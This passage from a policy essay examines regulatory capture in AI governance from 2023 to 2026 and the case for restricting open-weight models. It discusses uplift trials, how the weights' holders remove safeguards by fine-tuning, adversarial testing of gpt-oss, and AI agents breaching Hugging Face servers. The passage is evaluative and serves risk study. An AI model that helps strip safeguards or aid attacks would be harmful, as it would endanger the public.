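Governments also depend on companies for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who have a stake in the outcome.

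Staff also move between AI companies and regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) notes that the people qualified to regulate AI are often those qualified to build it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds lobbying and campaign finance as ways companies can influence regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that none of this has to be corrupt. An official who spent five years at OpenAI might honestly believe that OpenAI's way of testing models is the only sensible one.

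The same paper warns that groups besides AI companies could capture an AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and they might press a powerful regulator to protect their jobs in the name of safety.

### Two opposite accusations

Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) explains why AI is particularly prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. These are good reasons to suspect capture in general, but they do not show that any particular rule has been captured. The gap in knowledge between companies and everyone else is also one of the main reasons to regulate AI.

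For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts what capture of American policy on general-purpose AI would look like. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research, and nine mentioned information management. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status companies, and seven mentioned industry's influence on the media.

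These numbers count the experts who raised each channel. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it worked, and 17 people is a small sample. The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Their main concern was not the popular one, that large companies want strict rules to drive out small ones.

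In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) accuse companies of using safety to avoid binding law, and *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) makes a related charge. Yew and Judge borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu. Some technologies help a company avoid existing law, for example by encrypting messages so thoroughly that it has nothing to hand over to investigators. Others help it influence future law. They put evaluations in the second group, because a company that designs the tests looks like the natural authority on what the rules should be, and can offer voluntary commitments in place of legal duties.

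Yew and Judge's evidence includes companies' own submissions to governments. In 2023 OpenAI described methods for evaluating risks and capabilities as "nascent" and suggested that governments should help them mature. Anthropic said much the same to California in 2024 and concluded that the state should not legislate "too prescriptively, too early". But evaluation science was in fact immature, so an honest expert could have written either submission. Yew and Judge describe a function that safety work can serve, and do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. Their account falls short of the proof of intent that Carpenter and Moss require.

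Yew and Judge also count open model releases among the techniques for changing the law, because companies have used openness to argue for exemptions. So a company that publishes its weights may be pursuing its own interests in Washington or Brussels as much as one that keeps them secret.

The two accusations lead to different predictions. If large companies want safety rules to keep out competitors, they should support binding rules that are harder on small developers, but if they are using safety arguments to avoid regulation, they should oppose binding rules and recommend voluntary ones.

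### The licensing proposals of 2023

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. He said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the other leaders, and that the law should not hold back small start-ups or open-source projects. IBM's representative at the hearing opposed a new agency and wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI instead. Later that month, Microsoft proposed licensing highly capable models. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licences for sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

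This looks like the barrier Stigler described, and some prominent researchers thought so. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, said some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Meta had an interest too, since it was publishing its models' weights and a licensing system would probably have made that harder.

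Altman's proposed threshold would have exempted small developers at first. But it was based on capability, and a given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach every year. A licensing rule that applied to only three companies in 2023 might have applied to dozens a few years later, including many open-weight developers, unless the agency kept raising the threshold.

OpenAI's behaviour in Europe supports the other accusation. In June 2023 Time magazine published documents showing that the company had lobbied the European Union not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act, a label that would have brought stricter legal duties. Within a year, OpenAI had asked for a licensing agency in the United States and lighter rules in Europe. It may have thought the European category was badly designed, or found it easier to support a distant proposal than a law that was about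 to pass.

Congress never created the licensing system, so policy did not shift and there was no capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, whatever OpenAI intended. Altman later changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before companies release models would be disastrous for American leadership.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is a better test because it nearly became law. In its final form, it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, hire outside auditors every year and take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. California's attorney general could have sued developers who didn't comply.

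OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that Congress should handle the matter and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, supported it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic asked for changes in July and, after getting many of them, wrote in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

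Most of the largest companies did not see the bill as helping them, and its $100 million threshold spared nearly every start-up from direct compliance. But critics made a more sophisticated argument, that the bill would hurt start-ups and universities indirectly. A developer remained responsible for modified versions of its model unless somebody else spent at least $10 million on the modification. Meta might therefore have stopped publishing its best models, and start-ups and universities would then have lost a free model to build on. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt academic and open-source work in this way.

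This argument shows that exempting small companies does not always protect them. But it does not show capture, because the rule would have most directly hurt Meta, one of the largest companies in the world. The argument also depends on how Meta would have reacted, which nobody knows.

The changes to the bill better fit the accusation of avoiding regulation, because a company deliberately pushed for them. Anthropic had asked legislators to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the attorney general's power to act before any harm occurred, and in August they largely did both. It is less clear whether the changes went against the public interest. A developer that faces a lawsuit only after a catastrophe has less reason to be careful beforehand, but detailed rules based on immature tests might have required a lot of useless work.

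Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He said the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was nearly the opposite of the usual worry that safety rules burden small developers. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that Anthropic had endorsed. It mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

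Meanwhile, large technology companies were trying to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed pause on state AI laws from President Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the pause as a top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. This is strong evidence that some incumbents preferred fewer rules and that their money did not guarantee them the policy they wanted.

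### Illinois and Massachusetts in 2026

Illinois passed a law in 2026, SB 315, that requires the largest AI companies to publish safety plans, undergo annual independent audits and report critical incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and Apple, opposed it, saying it would expose sensitive systems to untested auditors.

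Anthropic's head of state policy said that the law's requirements matched what leading developers already did voluntarily. A press report reposted by SoylentNews infers that large companies may benefit from duties they can easily meet but smaller companies cannot. That is plausible for a company just above the law's threshold, like the one in the example that earns $500 million, but much less so for a ten-person start-up, because the law applies only to the largest developers. The statement also supports the opposite criticism, that the law may not make anyone much safer because it requires what companies already do. Its main value would be to stop them from abandoning those practices later.

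The two companies then took different positions on proposed AI rules in Massachusetts. On 24 July, the state Senate approved a $575 million economic development bill that included the rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The rules would require independent reviews of leading laboratories' frontier models at least once every 120 days, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (2026). Reviewers would assess whether the models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The state would publish the findings but could not use them to halt development.

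Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI preferred that states copy Illinois, where the annual audit mainly checks whether a company has followed its own safety guidelines. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He also warned that the reviews would slow the release of models that could help defend against cyberattacks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* also places Google on the opposite side from Anthropic.

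A wish to keep out start-ups cannot explain much of this disagreement, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all very large. But a rule can also favour one large company over another. If Anthropic already tested its models every few months, the Massachusetts proposal would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that did not. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for its position, since an audit against its own guidelines is easier to pass than an outsider's assessment of the danger. There is no public evidence that either company chose its position for these reasons, and neither has published how much it would have to change its practices under each approach.

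The Massachusetts House and Governor Maura Healey still had to agree to the proposal, and Healey had not included the AI rules in her own version of the bill. Such negotiations used to have a deadline at the end of July, but *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (Healy, 2026) reports that new rules let legislators finish them later. The AI rules were still a proposal in September.

### The antitrust exemption

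On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a bill that concerns competition more directly than any of these state laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If Heron's developer and its biggest rival agreed to delay their next models by three months, they would restrict what customers could buy, and a court might treat the agreement as illegal even if both companies were sincerely worried about safety.

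The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other with listed security risks, including help with making biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control over a model, and theft or distillation by hostile countries. They could also agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or use of AI to reduce those risks. The exemption has no size limit, so a start-up could use it, though a delay by small companies alone would rarely achieve much.

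The sponsors mostly talked about distillation. A summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. That would justify letting companies warn each other about suspicious accounts, but it is a weaker justification for letting them agree on when to release their products.

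The case for joint delays is that companies in a race may all release too early. Each might prefer to test for another three months, but only if its competitors do the same. An August essay in Just Security makes this argument and says that legal uncertainty discourages useful cooperation. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already public, possibly because they feared sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators.

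The bill has some real protections against abuse. Companies must notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay. If they are sued, they must prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had any other purpose. The head of the trade group ACT praised these limits in a statement from Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

The protections have gaps, however. The companies must give notice of a delay but need not wait for approval. The government must keep the notices secret, so a customer or competitor might not learn that the agreement existed. The bill's exemption for sharing information expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but the bill does not repeat this exclusion for joint delays and restrictions. Once the companies have proved their purpose, the attorney general can get an injunction only by showing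 that the agreement would probably increase security risks overall; harm to competition would not be enough.

Suppose several large companies agreed to deny access to any customer they suspected of distillation. This might stop a Chinese laboratory from copying Heron, but it might also cut off a legitimate American start-up that used Heron's outputs to train a cheaper model. If the start-up found out, it could sue, and the companies would have to prove that they had acted almost entirely for security. A court with access to their internal emails might well be able to tell whether they had. Without a lawsuit, hardly anyone outside the Justice Department could check.

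The argument intensified on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss limits on the pace of development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). But OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to do so.

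Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was highly suspicious of companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their position, according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

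Ferguson's suspicion about what the companies might gain is reasonable, but it is only part of the proof. The more useful objection is that the exemption may be unnecessary. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. If companies can already do everything that safety requires, an exemption would mainly protect unnecessary agreements.

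This objection is strong for information sharing, because in 2014 the antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. It is weaker for joint delays, because the 2014 statement did not clearly cover agreements about output or release dates. The legal risk is also real. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow down progress. As a sensible compromise, the Justice Department could review a specific proposed delay in advance, which its existing procedures may allow, and publish its reasons.

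Supporters had also tried to pass an antitrust exemption through the annual defence bill, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists only one step for the separate bill, its introduction in the Senate. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether companies that slow down together need special protection or ordinary antitrust law is enough.

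## The argument for restricting open-weight models, premise by premise

The case for restricting open-weight models rests on six premises:

1. Some models give serious help with cyber or biological attacks.
2. People who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. A release carries a large marginal risk.
5. A restriction would reduce that risk, even if other developers and countries go on publishing weights.
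6. The reduction is worth more than the resulting losses to research, competition, privacy and defence.

Whether a premise is true can depend on the model. Hardly anyone thinks a small model for sorting emails could help someone build a weapon, so the dispute is about the most capable open models and their successors.

### How much help models give attackers

The best public evidence on biology comes from a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps in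 making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on other measures. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

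So the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help. Specialists and professional forecasters had expected much more help. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would finish the central tasks. The models' high scores on written biology tests were also a poor guide to how much they would help. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

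The trial does not show that 2026 models are safe. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. GPT-5 became available two weeks before the end, and nobody used anything newer than Claude Opus 4.1. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that later models may not share. Participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. A trained biologist might also get more out of the same model than a novice, because she would recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, a real attack would be harder than the trial, because participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project.

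The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial. But the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed the samples without knowing who had used AI, so it would have been hard to bias the result.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) notes that in 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons, and that OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Both companies acted on uncertainty rather than on evidence that anyone had received such help.

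The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger and has changed faster. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) report that every model they tried in simulated computer networks scored zero unless given hints. Less than a year later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's real servers. A reassuring test of 2025 models is therefore weak evidence about 2026 models, which is as good a reason for caution about the biology trial as any of its statistical problems.

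The best open-weight models are weaker at hacking than the best closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. But the news site The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 set a new record for open-weight models by beating GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

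### Whether safeguards survive release

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with it, assuming the attacker had technical skill, a computing budget in the millions of dollars and OpenAI's own training methods. Their altered version almost never refused unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since the release.

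Refusals therefore do little to stop a determined person who has the weights. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start is more promising, because it would leave an attacker nothing to uncover.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They compiled a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology and searched the training data for those terms. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a classifier checked the suspicious documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering accounted for less than 1% of the computing power used in training.

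The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions related to biological threats. They were also substantially resistant to being taught the missing material, through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). Methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

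In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues accept that somebody who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, so the extra computing would hardly deter an attacker. They think good training material would be harder to get. The test questions and documents they borrowed covered fairly harmless topics, yet had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create. A more serious limitation is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, and no defence in the study withstood every combination of attacks. The models were also much weaker than commercial ones, and the researchers measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

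OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. Halving the material is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it, so this result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*. But it does mean that a developer's claim to have filtered its data gives little assurance unless somebody tests the model.

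Filtering training data is unlikely to work as well against hacking. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but it can hardly leave out programming. Wallace and colleagues also attributed most of gpt-oss's failures in their cyber tests to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, rather than a lack of specialised knowledge.

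Some newer research aims to make open-weight models safer by changing how developers train them. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, Dario Amodei mentioned work by Anthropic and the research firm AE Studio on "modular training" as one method that might help. It is still unclear whether such methods can protect a frontier model from a well-funded attacker.

### Whether anyone can undo a release

Both sides largely agree that nobody can undo a release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, who are mostly sympathetic to openness, accept this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). So does the AI Frontiers commentary *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues against most restrictions.

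Withdrawing a model could still have some effect. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which could remove a model or watch for misuse. That would inconvenience a casual troublemaker, but it would not stop a government, or a criminal group that had already downloaded the weights and could pay for its own servers.

Release is permanent, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. If a developer delays a harmless model for three months, users lose three months of use, whereas people may be able to misuse a dangerous model for years after its release. But waiting makes sense only if somebody will learn something useful in the meantime, and restrictions can also be hard to reverse. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) warns that the effects of strict rules on AI development may be impossible to undo,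 because the rules could give a few companies enough power to keep everyone else out.

### How to measure marginal risk

A model that explains how a virus spreads does not make anyone more dangerous if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues argue that research on open models often neglects this comparison with what is already available, and they set out six steps for analysing a particular threat. They apply these steps to fake sexual images of real people and to software that automatically finds security flaws.

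| Step | Finding security flaws | Faking sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the likely attackers | Hackers, from individuals to states, search software for flaws | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of celebrities or people they know |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
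| 3. Assess the existing defences | Companies use several layers of security and pay people to report flaws | Websites can take images down, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known cases of attackers succeeding with open models | Open models make realistic fakes much easier and have already caused harm |
| 5. Ask how easily defenders could respond | Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws | Very hard, because the models run on ordinary phones and laptops |
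| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that open models added little risk in the first case and a lot in the second. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. Those studies had not shown that open models made the public less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong.

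The conclusion about security flaws is now less well supported. It assumed that defenders would have better access to the best tools, but during the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face's own investigators had to use an open model because closed ones refused to help. That episode also shows why removing open models might not help.

For biology, Hong and colleagues compared people who had AI with people who had the internet, so their estimate of 1.4 measures what AI adds. But the AI group used leading closed models, which an attacker might also be able to trick into helping, so the estimate doesn't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights. That risk is whatever the weights would add to the help the attacker could already get from the internet, closed models and earlier open ones.

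OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came closer to measuring this. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They compared the biology version with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models. It was slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and worse on the rest. It was generally the best of the open models, but often by very little. In tests by the biosecurity charity SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The hacking version never beat o3.

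OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered models did not reach "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI uses that label for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company treated the small marginal risk as a reason to publish.

This was a sensible way to test an open model because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. Most developers have published nothing like it. The researchers did not give the rival models the same hostile training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. They may also have missed a better way to draw out its abilities. OpenAI also chose the tests for its own product, ran most of them and judged the results.

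Comparing each release only with the last one can also hide a growing danger. Suppose every new open model makes a certain attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous one did. No single release would look alarming, but after 15 releases the attack would be about twice as likely to succeed. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A developer could do so by comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could achieve in 2022 with a search engine, and by deciding in advance how much total help is too much.

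### What a delay can buy

If every American developer stopped publishing weights, anyone could still download Kimi K3. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in their article on open-weight safety that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable tests. A restriction in one country can therefore delay the spread of a capability but probably cannot prevent it.

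How much delay is possible depends partly on how far open models are behind closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, compared with its estimate of three months in October 2025. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, estimated a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026.

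These numbers are all in months rather than years, but they do not show a clear trend, because they come from different tests and partly measure different skills. They may also be too low, since a developer can train a model to do well on familiar public tests without making it equally good at real work.

A few months can matter in computer security. Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in hospital software in January, and an open model can do the same in June. Without any new law, the software's makers have five months to find the flaws with the closed model and fix them. If governments delay the open model by another six months, the makers have eleven. The extra time helps only if they have started the repairs but not finished them by June. AISI warned that the shrinking gap between closed and open models left defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder.

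The same few months would help less against a biological attack, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. Governments might use the time to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders, which Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend. Tighter screening would help, but governments could start on it now.

The benefit of a restriction also depends on the marginal risk of a release, which is the danger it adds to that of the open models already available. The argument for restriction is therefore most convincing when a new model is far better than those models, because publishing it could add a lot of danger and blocking it would help until another developer caught up. The argument is much less convincing for a model that is hardly better, since blocking it would achieve little.

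A delay would last only if China cooperated, because its developers now publish most of the leading open models. Amodei thinks cooperation is possible on biological weapons, since the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear them. He also says that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He is right, so the argument can't justify this popular kind of restriction even if every other premise is true.

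### Whether openness favours attackers or defenders

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues that keeping weights secret could be more dangerous than releasing them. He says nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer. A government that insisted on such a guarantee would have to restrict the public to using powerful models through tightly controlled services. The few people with full access would have an enormous advantage, because they could use the models to build better ones and, if the public relied on those models for information, influence what people believed. Other companies and governments would try to steal the weights or gain control of the organisations that had them.

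Howard would regulate harmful uses of models instead of their training, and would protect sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He also thinks most people would use powerful models to create and protect, so wide access would put more intelligence to work on defence. In computer security, having many independent people look for the same flaws has often made everyone safer.

The good intentions of most people matter less than Howard suggests, because one person might be enough to release a virus, whereas defenders would have to protect everybody. Punishing harmful use works well on a bank or a hospital, which has a reputation and money to lose, but it would not deter someone planning mass murder. Howard is more persuasive about power. A model that a small group could use to kill millions would also be dangerous under the sole control of a few companies. People who want to restrict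 such models need to explain who would restrain those companies.

Howard's argument is strongest against a permanent licensing system and weaker against a delay of several months, after which outsiders would get the model too. It also depends on how far the best private models are ahead of those anyone can download. A company with a four-month lead has an advantage, but not the dominance he fears.

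A commentary in AI Frontiers makes a more moderate case for openness. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less drastic measures cannot reduce. Companies that sell DNA, banks that block suspicious payments and firms that fix software could prevent harm without restricting the weights. The commentary warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent essential technology from a few companies. It also claims that even the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages in August 2025. The biology trial supports something close to that for novices, but the claim is out of date for hacking.

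The clearest evidence of danger would be a successful attack, and by then the weights would be public. AI Frontiers does not fully answer this objection to demanding confident evidence. A government therefore needs to be able to act on weaker evidence, such as trials with harmless substitutes and tests of deliberately altered models. It should still need some evidence, because otherwise an official or a competitor could block any model by imagining a disaster.

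Amodei doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and biology is his main example. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but defending against it would take years even if everything went well. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that developed Covid-19 vaccines unusually fast but still needed a huge effort to make and deliver them. Shevlane and Dafoe drew the same distinction between software, which its makers can patch, and problems that have no quick repair.

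Amodei is probably right that biology favours attackers once they have a working weapon. Whether AI will make the weapon easy to produce is much less certain. The only large laboratory trial found that AI helped modestly, and participants had trouble even with simplified tasks. Amodei runs a company that sells access to closed models, but he presents his view as a worry and wants tests to settle it. Tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country could make and distribute a vaccine, which is half of the comparison between attack and defence.

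The losses from a restriction also need careful measurement. Kapoor and colleagues describe scientists who needed a model without safety filters to simulate online behavior, including abuse. Open weights also let people other than the developer decide what a model should refuse, and they save smaller companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million at February 2024 prices. By August 2025, according to AI Frontiers, people had published more than 140,000 modified versions of Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

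However, most of these benefits would remain if a restriction applied only to the newest and most capable models. A hospital can summarise patients' records on its own machines with last year's model. Someone studying a capability that only the newest models have would lose more, as would a security team facing attackers with better tools. Defenders of openness should therefore count only the benefits that a release adds to those of existing open models, just as they ask their opponents to count only the marginal risk.

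For biology, the reduction in risk from restricting a model would outweigh the losses if good tests showed that the model gave ordinary people substantial practical help in causing harm and no comparable model was already available. The possible harm is large enough to justify a delay of some months. No public evidence shows that any current open-weight model meets these conditions. For hacking, the gains and losses from restriction are closer to equal, because defenders benefit from the same models and can repair software quickly when they find a flaw. The best policy might be to give defenders early access and publish the weights later.

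### Between a ban and unconditional release

Several proposals would let most developers publish weights while restricting a few models. The least demanding would require testing. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but would accept requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation, share the findings with a government institute and explain their decision to release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. They disagree mainly about what should happen if the tests find a danger.

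Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release as an answer. A developer could publish most models openly. If a model passed a danger threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, as with sensitive records in medical databases such as the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with it in a "sandbox", a controlled environment, without holding the weights. A model could move to a more open tier as safeguards improved. Özcan and colleagues admit that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

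Restricted downloads have a poor record. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within weeks anyone could find them online. One leak is enough to defeat the restriction, so a sandbox, where researchers use the model without downloading its weights, is safer for a truly dangerous model. But a sandbox gives researchers less freedom and makes them depend on whoever runs it. A developer running its own sandbox could refuse access to its critics.

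The tests for each tier should be done before the weights are public and should cover what a capable attacker could turn the model into, as OpenAI's did. Testers can learn little about that from the public version's refusals. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. It was available as a service from 16 July 2026, and its developer planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Eleven days is enough for a preliminary assessment of hacking skills but far too short for a laboratory trial like the one in Massachusetts, which took eight weeks before the analysis began. A tiered system would need either a longer gap between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights, or a way to use results from earlier models.

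Thorough tests are also expensive, so a rule that made every developer pay for tests like OpenAI's could protect OpenAI from competition. The legislature could avoid this by requiring thorough tests only for models that do well on cheaper initial tests, and by paying a public institute to do the rest of the testing.

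## The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. K3 came close to the best American models on many tasks, at about a third of the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Within two weeks most large American AI companies had taken a side on whether Washington should restrict such models. Their positions help test the claim that safety arguments follow commercial interest.

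### The threat of a ban

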